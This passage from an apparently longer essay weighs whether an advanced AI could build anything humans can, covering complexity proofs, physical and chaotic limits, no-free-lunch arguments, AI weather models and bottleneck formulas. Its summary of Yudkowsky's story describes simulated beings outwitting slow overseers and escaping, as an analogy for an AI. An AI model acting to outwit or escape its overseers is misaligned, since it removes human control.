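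Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody could predict in detail what a particular person will say next week. But the weather is also a complex system, and a computer model can produce a realistic storm even though it cannot predict the exact weather a month ahead. Similarly, a machine could be a good engineer without predicting what any living engineer would do. Evolution produced human intelligence without equations for it, so intelligence can arise without a complete model of itself. Landgrebe and Smith's point about unfamiliar cases is harder to answer in the abstract, because invention depends on handling them well. It is a reason to test machines on problems unlike any they have seen, but it does not show that machines must fail.

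### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but they deny that engineers can produce a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what humans do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program of limited size that behaves roughly as humans do.

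They set the standard very low. For each situation *s*, some set of behaviours B_s out of all possible behaviours B counts as human-like. With some reasonable chance of success, Dr Ingenia must find a program A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where *n* measures how complex the situations are and ε(*n*) is a small margin that does not shrink too quickly as *n* grows. If there were ten possible behaviours and two were human-like, a program choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time, and hers would only have to do slightly better.

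Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable by linking it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of data, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could apply it to the samples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh data. If one of them clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that problem to be intractable. (Strictly, this depends on a standard conjecture in computer science that almost every expert believes but nobody has proved.)

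They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. If correct, this would be a serious problem for forecasts that machine learning will soon produce a thinking machine, but it would not affect the claim that a machine could think in principle.

Guerzhoy's (2024) reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia needs a method that can learn from one source of data, human behaviour, but the proof assumes a method that can learn from any source that a fast program could generate. Some of those sources are designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of the scrambling functions used in cryptography. It is well known that no method can learn everything, but this does not show that no method can learn human behaviour.

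Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to recognising pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, yet neural networks learned to do that. It would even apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below a fixed value, which is trivial to learn. The step from the theorem to the conclusion about human-like AI must therefore be wrong.

A defender of the proof might say that people can carry out almost any procedure, including the scrambling functions, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. But people have small working memories and usually write down the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy replies that learning the procedure may become much easier if the data include those steps. He adds that every learning method starts with a bias towards certain kinds of pattern, and a suitable bias can make a hard task manageable. For example,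 networks designed around the structure of images learn to recognise them more easily. Children, who start with brains shaped by evolution, may be another example, since they learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like humans, and nobody else has proved it. But the central claim does not depend on this. A program could design good turbines even if it behaved nothing like a human engineer.

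### Hands, tools and institutions

A machine that could do all the intellectual work would still replace only part of what humans contribute. No individual has built anything like a modern aeroplane from scratch. Billions of people, with hands and tools, work through companies, universities and governments, and use what earlier generations wrote down. Bostrom argues that humans owe their achievements largely to having better brains than other animals, rather than to belonging to a large society, and cites the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as evidence. But *Superintelligence 5* notes that even those bands inherited knowledge from many earlier generations. They also had the same kind of brain as people who build aeroplanes, so better brains alone cannot explain aeroplanes.

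The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of the book appears in *Superintelligence 8*, also objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Engineers in poor countries, for example, can read most of the same journals as engineers elsewhere, but a contributor to *Superintelligence 5* points out that a village with only machetes, knives and hammers cannot manufacture a mosquito net, however useful it would be. Even villagers who knew how to make one would still need the fibre and machinery.

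An AI would likewise need to have or acquire these means. It might pay people, persuade them or direct robots, or its owners might give it what it needs. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* predicts that people will connect a capable AI to the physical world because they will want its help with hard problems. It also concedes that obtaining and processing raw materials could be the AI's main limit at first. Experiments and construction would also take time, even with plenty of materials and willing helpers.

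## What could no intelligence do, however great?

Even with unlimited materials and willing helpers, a superintelligence could not send a message faster than light, or write a program that detects every endless loop in other programs. Such limits mean that no machine can do everything. But the central claim compares AI with humans, so a limit counts against the claim only if it restricts machines more than people.

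### Light, energy and heat

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so an AI on Earth that sent a question to a probe there would wait more than eight years for the answer. This also limits how large a fast mind can be. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth, which would feel like 11 minutes to a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person. The distant parts of a planet-sized computer would therefore work together more like colleagues exchanging emails than parts of a single fast brain.

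Energy is conserved, so no machine can give out more than it takes in. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne starship to a tenth of the speed of light requires at least 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly three-quarters of the energy the world uses in a year. A better engine would waste less energy, but it could not lower this minimum.

Computation also requires a minimum amount of energy, at least when it erases information. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a physical constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts uses about 240 million times that much energy per operation. An operation involves many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but there is still a lot of room for improvement. A computer that never erased anything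 could in principle avoid this minimum.

Landauer's minimum is a more serious obstacle to blind guessing. A 256-bit secret key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If each guess erased just one bit at room temperature, trying them all would take more energy than two trillion stars like the Sun give out in ten billion years. A superintelligence that wanted the key would have to find a flaw in the code or get the key from someone who had it.

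### Problems that defeat every program

In 1936 Turing proved that some precise questions have no general method of solution. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so H is wrong either way. H therefore cannot exist, and greater intelligence would not help anyone write it.

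Turing's proof rules out a method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. But programmers can often prove that a particular program will stop, and they can write in a restricted style that makes this easy to prove. An AI could do the same, since it needs to understand only the programs it will use. Humans have no known way around Turing's result either, unless Penrose is right that brains do something no computer can.

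Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. A computer that checked 10¹⁵ routes a second would finish in about a minute, but with 30 cities it would need about 140 million years.

Cleverer methods can solve the 30-city problem in well under a second, but nobody knows a method that stays fast for every list as the lists get longer. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

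A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solved well in the cases people care about. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need a method that works quickly on every possible map. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a fast method whose route is never more than 50% longer than the shortest one, provided that going directly between two places is never longer than a detour. In practice, other methods usually get within a few per cent. Researchers have also found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

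This does not work for every NP-hard problem. For some, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, even a roughly correct answer is hard to guarantee. An engineer can sometimes avoid such a problem by changing the design.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaotic systems can be hard to predict even when their rules are simple, because a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos sets a low limit on some of a superintelligence's abilities. They define a superintelligence as something with as much thinking power as anyone likes, but still subject to physical law.

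The example that AI Impacts works through is an idealised game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each of radius *R*, with a gap of at least *L* between any two. Imagine two balls whose paths are parallel but a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles, and therefore leave in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least

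(2*L*/*R*) × *d*

apart. If *R* is 2 centimetres and *L* is 5 centimetres, the distance between them grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

Suppose a player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the uncertainty is 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or about 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk in the middle or miss it.

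Better measurement helps very little. Each extra bounce requires five times the precision, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely lets the player predict only about four more bounces (5⁴ is 625). More computing power doesn't help once the player can calculate the path from the measurements.

AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the best precision physics allows, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. This limit seems too strict. The effect is weaker for heavier objects, and for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second it would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But that ten-million-fold improvement would extend the prediction by only ten bounces, and tiny vibrations in the ball and disks would probably make the prediction fail before then.

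### Has AI broken the two-week limit on weather forecasts?

Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. The figure goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit might be absolute. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement adds less extra time than the one before. If the first improvement added four days, the next two, the next one and so on, the total would never exceed eight days, however many improvements were made.

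Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the process to forecast further ahead. They compared its forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, with the actual weather. Then they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecasts fit better.

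When they fitted the first 14 days in this way, the average error at ten days fell by 86%, and all 732 forecasts improved. They also fitted 61 of the forecasts over 32 days, and these remained useful for 27.5 days by a standard measure of how well a forecast matches departures from normal weather.

However, Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, so nobody could use their method to forecast next month. They claim that suitable starting conditions exist. They point out that the adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the adjusted estimates could be closer to the truth.

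The adjustments could instead be making up for GraphCast's own faults. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different neural network, Pangu-Weather. The error at four days fell by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the gap, but Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments correct both measurement errors and GraphCast's own.

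These networks may not be chaotic in the same way as the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. It attributes this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average without also reproducing the errors they cause.

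Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward by different amounts of time. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues switched from 24-hour steps to one-hour steps, the growth of tiny errors looked much more like that in physics-based models, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. They found the same pattern in a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks given everything.

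An adjustment that lasts for weeks in GraphCast might therefore disappear much sooner in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim, however, suspect that small errors affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought, because their forecasts matched real weather. The evidence so far doesn't settle which view is right. In their review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), Beucler, Neelin and colleagues write that the longer predictability can arise "within AI models" and that methods like Vonich and Hakim's do not remove the limits set by chaos.

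AI weather forecasting gives another reason to check what a claimed limit assumes. One estimate that Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite implied that forecasting from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. Today's neural networks make good forecasts after training on about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn patterns that apply to many different days.

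### Avoiding, damping and steering chaos

People usually deal with chaos without predicting it. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that weather forecasts help, but people also find ways of "handling whatever weather happens", such as building houses with roofs.

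Engineers can also stabilize an unstable system. A broom balanced on a person's palm will soon fall if the hand stays still, but small corrections can keep it upright indefinitely. The person doesn't have to predict where the broom would have gone, because each correction removes the error before it can grow.

Chaos can even make a system easier to control, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA redirected a spacecraft that had been monitoring the Sun. The spacecraft had little fuel to spare, but small engine burns and repeated passes of the Moon were enough to get it to a comet in 1985. But steering requires repeated measurement and correction, and another LessWrong commenter adds that steering becomes much harder when other people are watching and pushing back.

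Many designs require predicting only averages. An aircraft engineer can't predict every swirl of air behind a wing but can predict the drag on it well enough to build the aeroplane. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable, but add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, making even averages unreliable. Chaos therefore seems a bigger problem for an AI predicting what a particular person will do next year than for one designing a turbine.

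### The no-free-lunch theorem

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against general intelligence using the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result he summarised as "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concluded that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, so an octopus's intelligence, for example, is specialised for being an octopus.

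*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a simple version of the theorem. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and we know that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, because the simplest rule that fits leaves every number unchanged. But 19¹⁶ (about 288 quintillion) rules fit the three examples, and exactly one in 19 of them gives each possible answer for 0. Someone who considered all the rules equally likely would learn nothing about 0 from the examples.

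If every conceivable problem counts equally, a learner that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. Every learner therefore has to favour some possibilities before it sees any data.

In his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that using it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". It proves only that nobody can beat brute-force search on random problems. Yudkowsky replied at greater length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that the real world is full of patterns, and that a learner can do well across a very wide range of situations by looking for them.

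He illustrates this with a rule for predicting coin tosses, usually credited to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After a thousand heads and no tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at about 99.9%. Someone who considered every sequence of tosses equally likely would still say 50%. The rule works for coins with any bias, and if the coin turns out to be fair, it soon settles near 50% and loses very little accuracy. It can't recognise a coin that always alternates between heads and tails, but a person can, so a person is a more general learner than the rule. Yudkowsky argues that humans are likewise more general than octopuses, and that this is why humans have walked on the Moon.

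*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) uses real data to support the claim about patterns. A computer can hardly ever compress data chosen at random from all the possibilities, because the data has no pattern, but it can greatly compress the datasets people use. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues that human-like AI is intractable has a similar weakness, because it also concerns sources of data far stranger than the one that matters.

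The theorem leaves open where a learner's initial preferences should come from. They can't come entirely from experience, because the theorem also applies to learning which preferences lead to good predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring rules that a short program can express, given the information the learner already has. The halting problem prevents any computer from following this method exactly, but a computer can approximate it. Humans have no advantage here, because their preferences evolved without any guarantee that they would suit rocket design.

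Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) gave Chollet's argument a new form in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that humans aren't general either. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, loses to a computer. Yann LeCun, a co-author, had already called general intelligence an illusion. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that brains and AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, though he conceded that any practical system has to specialise to some extent (as reported by The Decoder). Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

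Both sides could be right without refuting the central claim. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want AI that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do". They consider this goal, which is close to the central claim, more realistic than complete generality.

### Why shared limits leave the comparison standing

Physics and mathematics limit what anyone can build, whether human or AI. The central claim is that a sufficiently advanced AI could build anything humans could build. The impossibility of a perpetual motion machine doesn't refute this claim, because humans couldn't build one either. A counterexample would have to be something that humans could build and such an AI could not.

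Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that some human abilities depend on chaos in the brain that amplifies atomic-scale events, which would make a brain extremely hard to copy on an ordinary computer. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that people can reliably get to the Moon, and unpredictable noise can't explain a reliable ability. If noise helps at all, a random number generator should work just as well. The reply seems right for the ability to invent things.

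Another commenter objects that an AI could fall short of omniscience and still be better than humans. An AI that did the work of ten trillion unusually capable people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be far ahead of humans even though it was subject to all the same limits.

Limits that humans and AI share matter more to the claim that AI would build things sooner. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child already plays perfectly. Similarly, if most of the wait for a technology is for a physical process that nobody can speed up, AI will not build it much sooner than humans would. Limits can also rule out particular forecasts. An AI launching from Earth today could not land people on a planet a hundred light-years away within fifty years, but no known law of physics or mathematics forbids ending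 ageing in that time.

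## How much of the time needed can faster thinking save?

The third premise is that a machine can do the intellectual work behind a technology faster than humans can, and the fourth is that nothing else the technology requires is missing. How much time AI would save depends on both. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than human inventors will finish a project far sooner if they would spend most of it thinking, but not if they would spend most of it waiting for cells to grow or for builders to finish a laboratory.

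### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kelly, the technology writer, objects to the forecasts on these grounds in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". He quotes a scenario from the other side in which the AI works out how to design proteins within hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, it receives by courier the ingredients of a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

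Kelly thinks this scenario confuses intelligence with work. He calls the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems "thinkism." Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but somebody would still have to check it against real cells, which would run at their usual speed.

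He overstates his case when he claims that no intelligence could work out how the body functions by reading everything scientists have published. He gives no argument for this, and people do find new things in old papers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of researchers had described what fish oil does to the blood, and another had described what goes wrong in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Nobody had connected the two. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small trial published in 1989 gave his idea some support. He came up with the idea just by reading, but testing it on patients took months.

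Kelly expects AI to accelerate science and hopes it will do so significantly, so he is objecting to forecasts of instant results. His objection leaves open whether AI would need a tenth of the time humans would, or nine-tenths.

### What limits the returns to intelligence?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) tries to estimate how much AI could speed up progress. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but he also used to work in biology and neuroscience. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory work. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

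Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine and everything else unchanged. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence, and he lists five factors that could limit its returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people all take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
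- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an AI that respected people would not simply override them. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
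- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

He expects all of these limits except the laws of physics to weaken over time. An AI might develop a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals, or design the instrument that collects the missing data. He therefore expects AI to achieve less at first than later, once it has found ways around the limits.

### A century of biology in a decade

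Amodei predicts that such an AI would produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that cleverer researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and these people often have little money. Many of the discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

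The CRISPR example is good evidence that a shortage of ideas can cause long delays. But it covers only the discovery of the gene-editing method, not the development of medicines from it. Regulators first approved a CRISPR-based treatment in late 2023, eleven years after the paper that introduced the method. Like CRISPR, Amodei's other examples are successes chosen in hindsight. Biologists have also tried many promising ideas that did not work, and a cleverer researcher might have needed the same experiments to find that out.

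Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. To detect an effect half as large with the same confidence, researchers need about four times as many patients. A drug that works very well therefore needs a smaller trial, and regulators tend to approve it faster, as they did with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months. Better thinking can therefore shorten the physical testing as well as the design, if it leads to more effective drugs. Ageing is harder, since it may take decades to show that a treatment adds twenty years to people's lives. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would give an answer sooner, but researchers would first need evidence that the markers predict how long people live.

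Amodei is open to the idea that AI could produce 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one. If the 1,000 years of progress took ten years, both would be hundredfold speed-ups, but they differ because experiments and new equipment take a minimum amount of time. If that minimum is three years, millions of AI copies working in parallel can get an enormous amount done in ten years, but in one year they can't finish any work that depends on those experiments or equipment.

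### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project would take humans *T* years. They spend a share *p* of that time thinking and the rest on everything else, such as experiments and construction. If a machine does the thinking *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes

(1 − *p*)*T* + *pT*/*s*

years. Dividing *T* by this gives

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used similar reasoning in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer speeds it up less than people hope.

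Suppose a project would take 100 years, 90 of them spent thinking. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in 0.09 years, or about a month, but the other ten years would remain. The project would take about 10.1 years, so thinking 1,000 times faster would make the whole project only about ten times faster.

| Share of the 100 years spent thinking | Years if thinking is 10 times faster | Years if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Years if thinking takes no time |
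|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 50.1 | 50 |
| 90% | 19 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 10.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Once a machine thinks 1,000 times faster, speeding up its thinking further saves almost no time in the first two rows. Reducing the other work saves much more. If better design halves the ten years of experiments, the project takes about 5.1 years, whereas infinitely fast thinking alone would only bring it down to ten.

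By the same formula, if Amodei's AI thinks 100 times faster than people and nothing else changes, biology speeds up tenfold, as he forecasts, only if thinking currently takes up at least 91% of the time. Thinking would have to take up all of the time if the AI were only ten times faster.

A high *p* is more plausible than it sounds to anyone who has spent weeks growing cells, because a record of how biologists spend their working days would understate it. Most of the 25 years before people used CRISPR to edit genes passed because nobody had seen the opportunity, not because other experiments had to happen first. Such delays count as thinking time. Amodei also expects AI to shorten the rest of the work by running many experiments at once and needing fewer of them.

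### How far can better design cut the experiments?

Suppose that one of 1,024 water samples contains a toxin, and that the test for it takes a month but works on mixtures. Testing the samples one at a time would take about 43 years on average. A tester could instead mix some water from half the samples, test the mixture to learn which half contains the toxin, and repeat the process with that half, finding the toxic sample in ten months.

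An even better method is to number the samples from 0 to 1,023 in binary, so that each has a label of ten 0s and 1s. The tester then makes one mixture for each digit, containing a little of every sample that has a 1 in that position, and tests all ten mixtures at once. The results give the label of the toxic sample. If the first, third and fourth mixtures are toxic and the others are clean, the label is 1011000000, which is sample 704. This takes one month and ten tests.

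A cleverer experimenter has therefore cut 43 years to a month without faster equipment. The bottleneck formula on its own doesn't account for this, because it treats the experimental time as fixed. But getting below a month would require inventing a faster test. The saving also depends on knowing all the possibilities in advance. When the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, the experiments have to be done in sequence. A more intelligent experimenter could foresee and prepare for more of the possible results, though perhaps not the surprising ones, which often matter most.

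### Physics from three frames of video

It takes at least ten yes-or-no results to be sure of identifying one sample among 1,024, because each result is guaranteed to rule out only half of the remaining samples. Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit on what anyone can learn from data, but argues in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that it is far higher than people assume.

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, one star a second, in a pattern of bright and dim that can be read as ones and zeros. The message stops after about four million bits, or a month and a half. People work out that it is a kind of picture, probably of objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and from these they infer how the objects move. They eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation running on a computer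 in the world shown in the pictures. The computer's owners are slow and not very bright, and humanity outwits them. The humans are in the position of an AI, with ten years to think about each new picture.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". Three frames matter because two positions give a speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing. Each frame also contains a lot of data, about 7.4 million bits for an uncompressed image of 640 by 480 pixels, although many of these bits repeat each other or record only the apple's colour.

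A computational physicist replies in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the frames do not contain the right information. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no sign of moving closer together, which looks like evidence against him. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their mutual gravity would pull each one only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. A gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, physicists needed heavy weights, a very sensitive balance and protection from draughts.

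Many other explanations fit the video. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The physicist illustrates the point with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

Commenters on the post reply that a superintelligence would not rely on the motion alone. It could also ask what kind of physics would allow apples to exist, and it might find Einstein's theory about as simple as Newton's. The spaceship example also supports Yudkowsky's argument more than the physicist suggests, because Einstein got to general relativity partly by noticing that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A superintelligence that took the spaceship seriously might reason the same way.

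Both sides may be right, because thinking of a theory is different from knowing that it is true. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity. Astronomers needed precise observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the Sun to find out whether the theory was correct. Builders need numbers as well as laws, and three frames of an apple do not reveal the mass of the Earth or the strength of gravity between two objects. Yudkowsky's own account of the limit allows for this, since a bit carries no information about a quantity that has no bearing on it.

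Biology depends much less than physics on short laws. The human genome has about three billion letters, which evolution arrived at partly by accident. Nobody could deduce them from general relativity, so someone had to read them from a cell. Similarly, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Even when scientists know the relevant laws, working out their consequences can take longer than running an experiment. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists usually use approximations, and quantum computers may eventually help, but often the fastest way to find out what a material does is to make some and measure it.

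The humans in Yudkowsky's story do not succeed by thought alone either. Before they escape, they read the physics papers of the beings who run the simulation, and they get laboratories in the beings' world to make the molecules they need. They learn far more from the experiments in those papers than the experimenters did, but they still rely on experiments that others had to do.

### The fast view

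In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. In their argument, AI increases the amount of research as well as its speed. The number of human researchers grows slowly because people take decades to raise and train, but the number of AI researchers can grow as fast as companies can add chips and make their programs more efficient.

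If that is right, AI could offset the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. Society would struggle to supply the 233-fold larger human workforce that the forty-doubling technology needed, but copies of a program might be enough, as long as the later doublings require more thought rather than bigger machines.

Forethought, the research organisation that published their essay, has also argued that AI could make industry grow much faster. If AI directs robots that can build more robots and factories, people no longer have to supply everything the fourth premise requires. If such an industry doubled in size every year, after ten years it would be about a thousand times larger and could run about a thousand times as many experiments.

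A critic can reply that the slowest step limits the whole process. If robots made 99% of their own parts, but people still had to make the last 1% and could make no more parts in total than before, production could increase at most a hundredfold, however fast the robots worked. Even if robots made every part, someone would still have to mine the metal and build the power stations. And a thousand more laboratories would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years.

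The best defense of the fast view is that people rarely need to speed up every step. If one route to a technology requires a ten-year experiment, a large and capable research effort can look for another route. Whether another exists depends on the technology, as it did for Bostrom's completion conjecture.

### The slow view

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI, making useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products, and they think adoption has its own limits to how fast it can happen. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained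 their workers.

Much practical knowledge is also specific to one place. An engineer who takes over a chemical plant has to learn which valve sticks and which supplier delivers late, and neither is likely to be in a textbook. An AI could learn such things quickly if someone told it or gave it sensors, but it couldn't deduce them.

The strongest reply, at least for the central claim, is that building something does not require everyone to use it. One well-funded laboratory could build a working fusion reactor long before most electricity came from fusion. The history of electricity is therefore better evidence about economic growth than about invention. It is still somewhat relevant to invention, because the laboratory has to buy magnets and steel from the rest of the economy.

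Economists have a more general version of the argument, often called the problem of weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that an economy can automate many tasks and still grow slowly, because essential tasks that are hard to improve hold it back. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simple formula for a process that needs two steps whose costs add together:

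1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Here *A* is the efficiency of the whole process, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. If both steps start at 1, *A* is 0.5. Making the second step a thousand times more efficient raises *A* only to 0.999, and no further improvement in that step could raise it above 1. This equation has the same form as the bottleneck formula, with costs in place of time.

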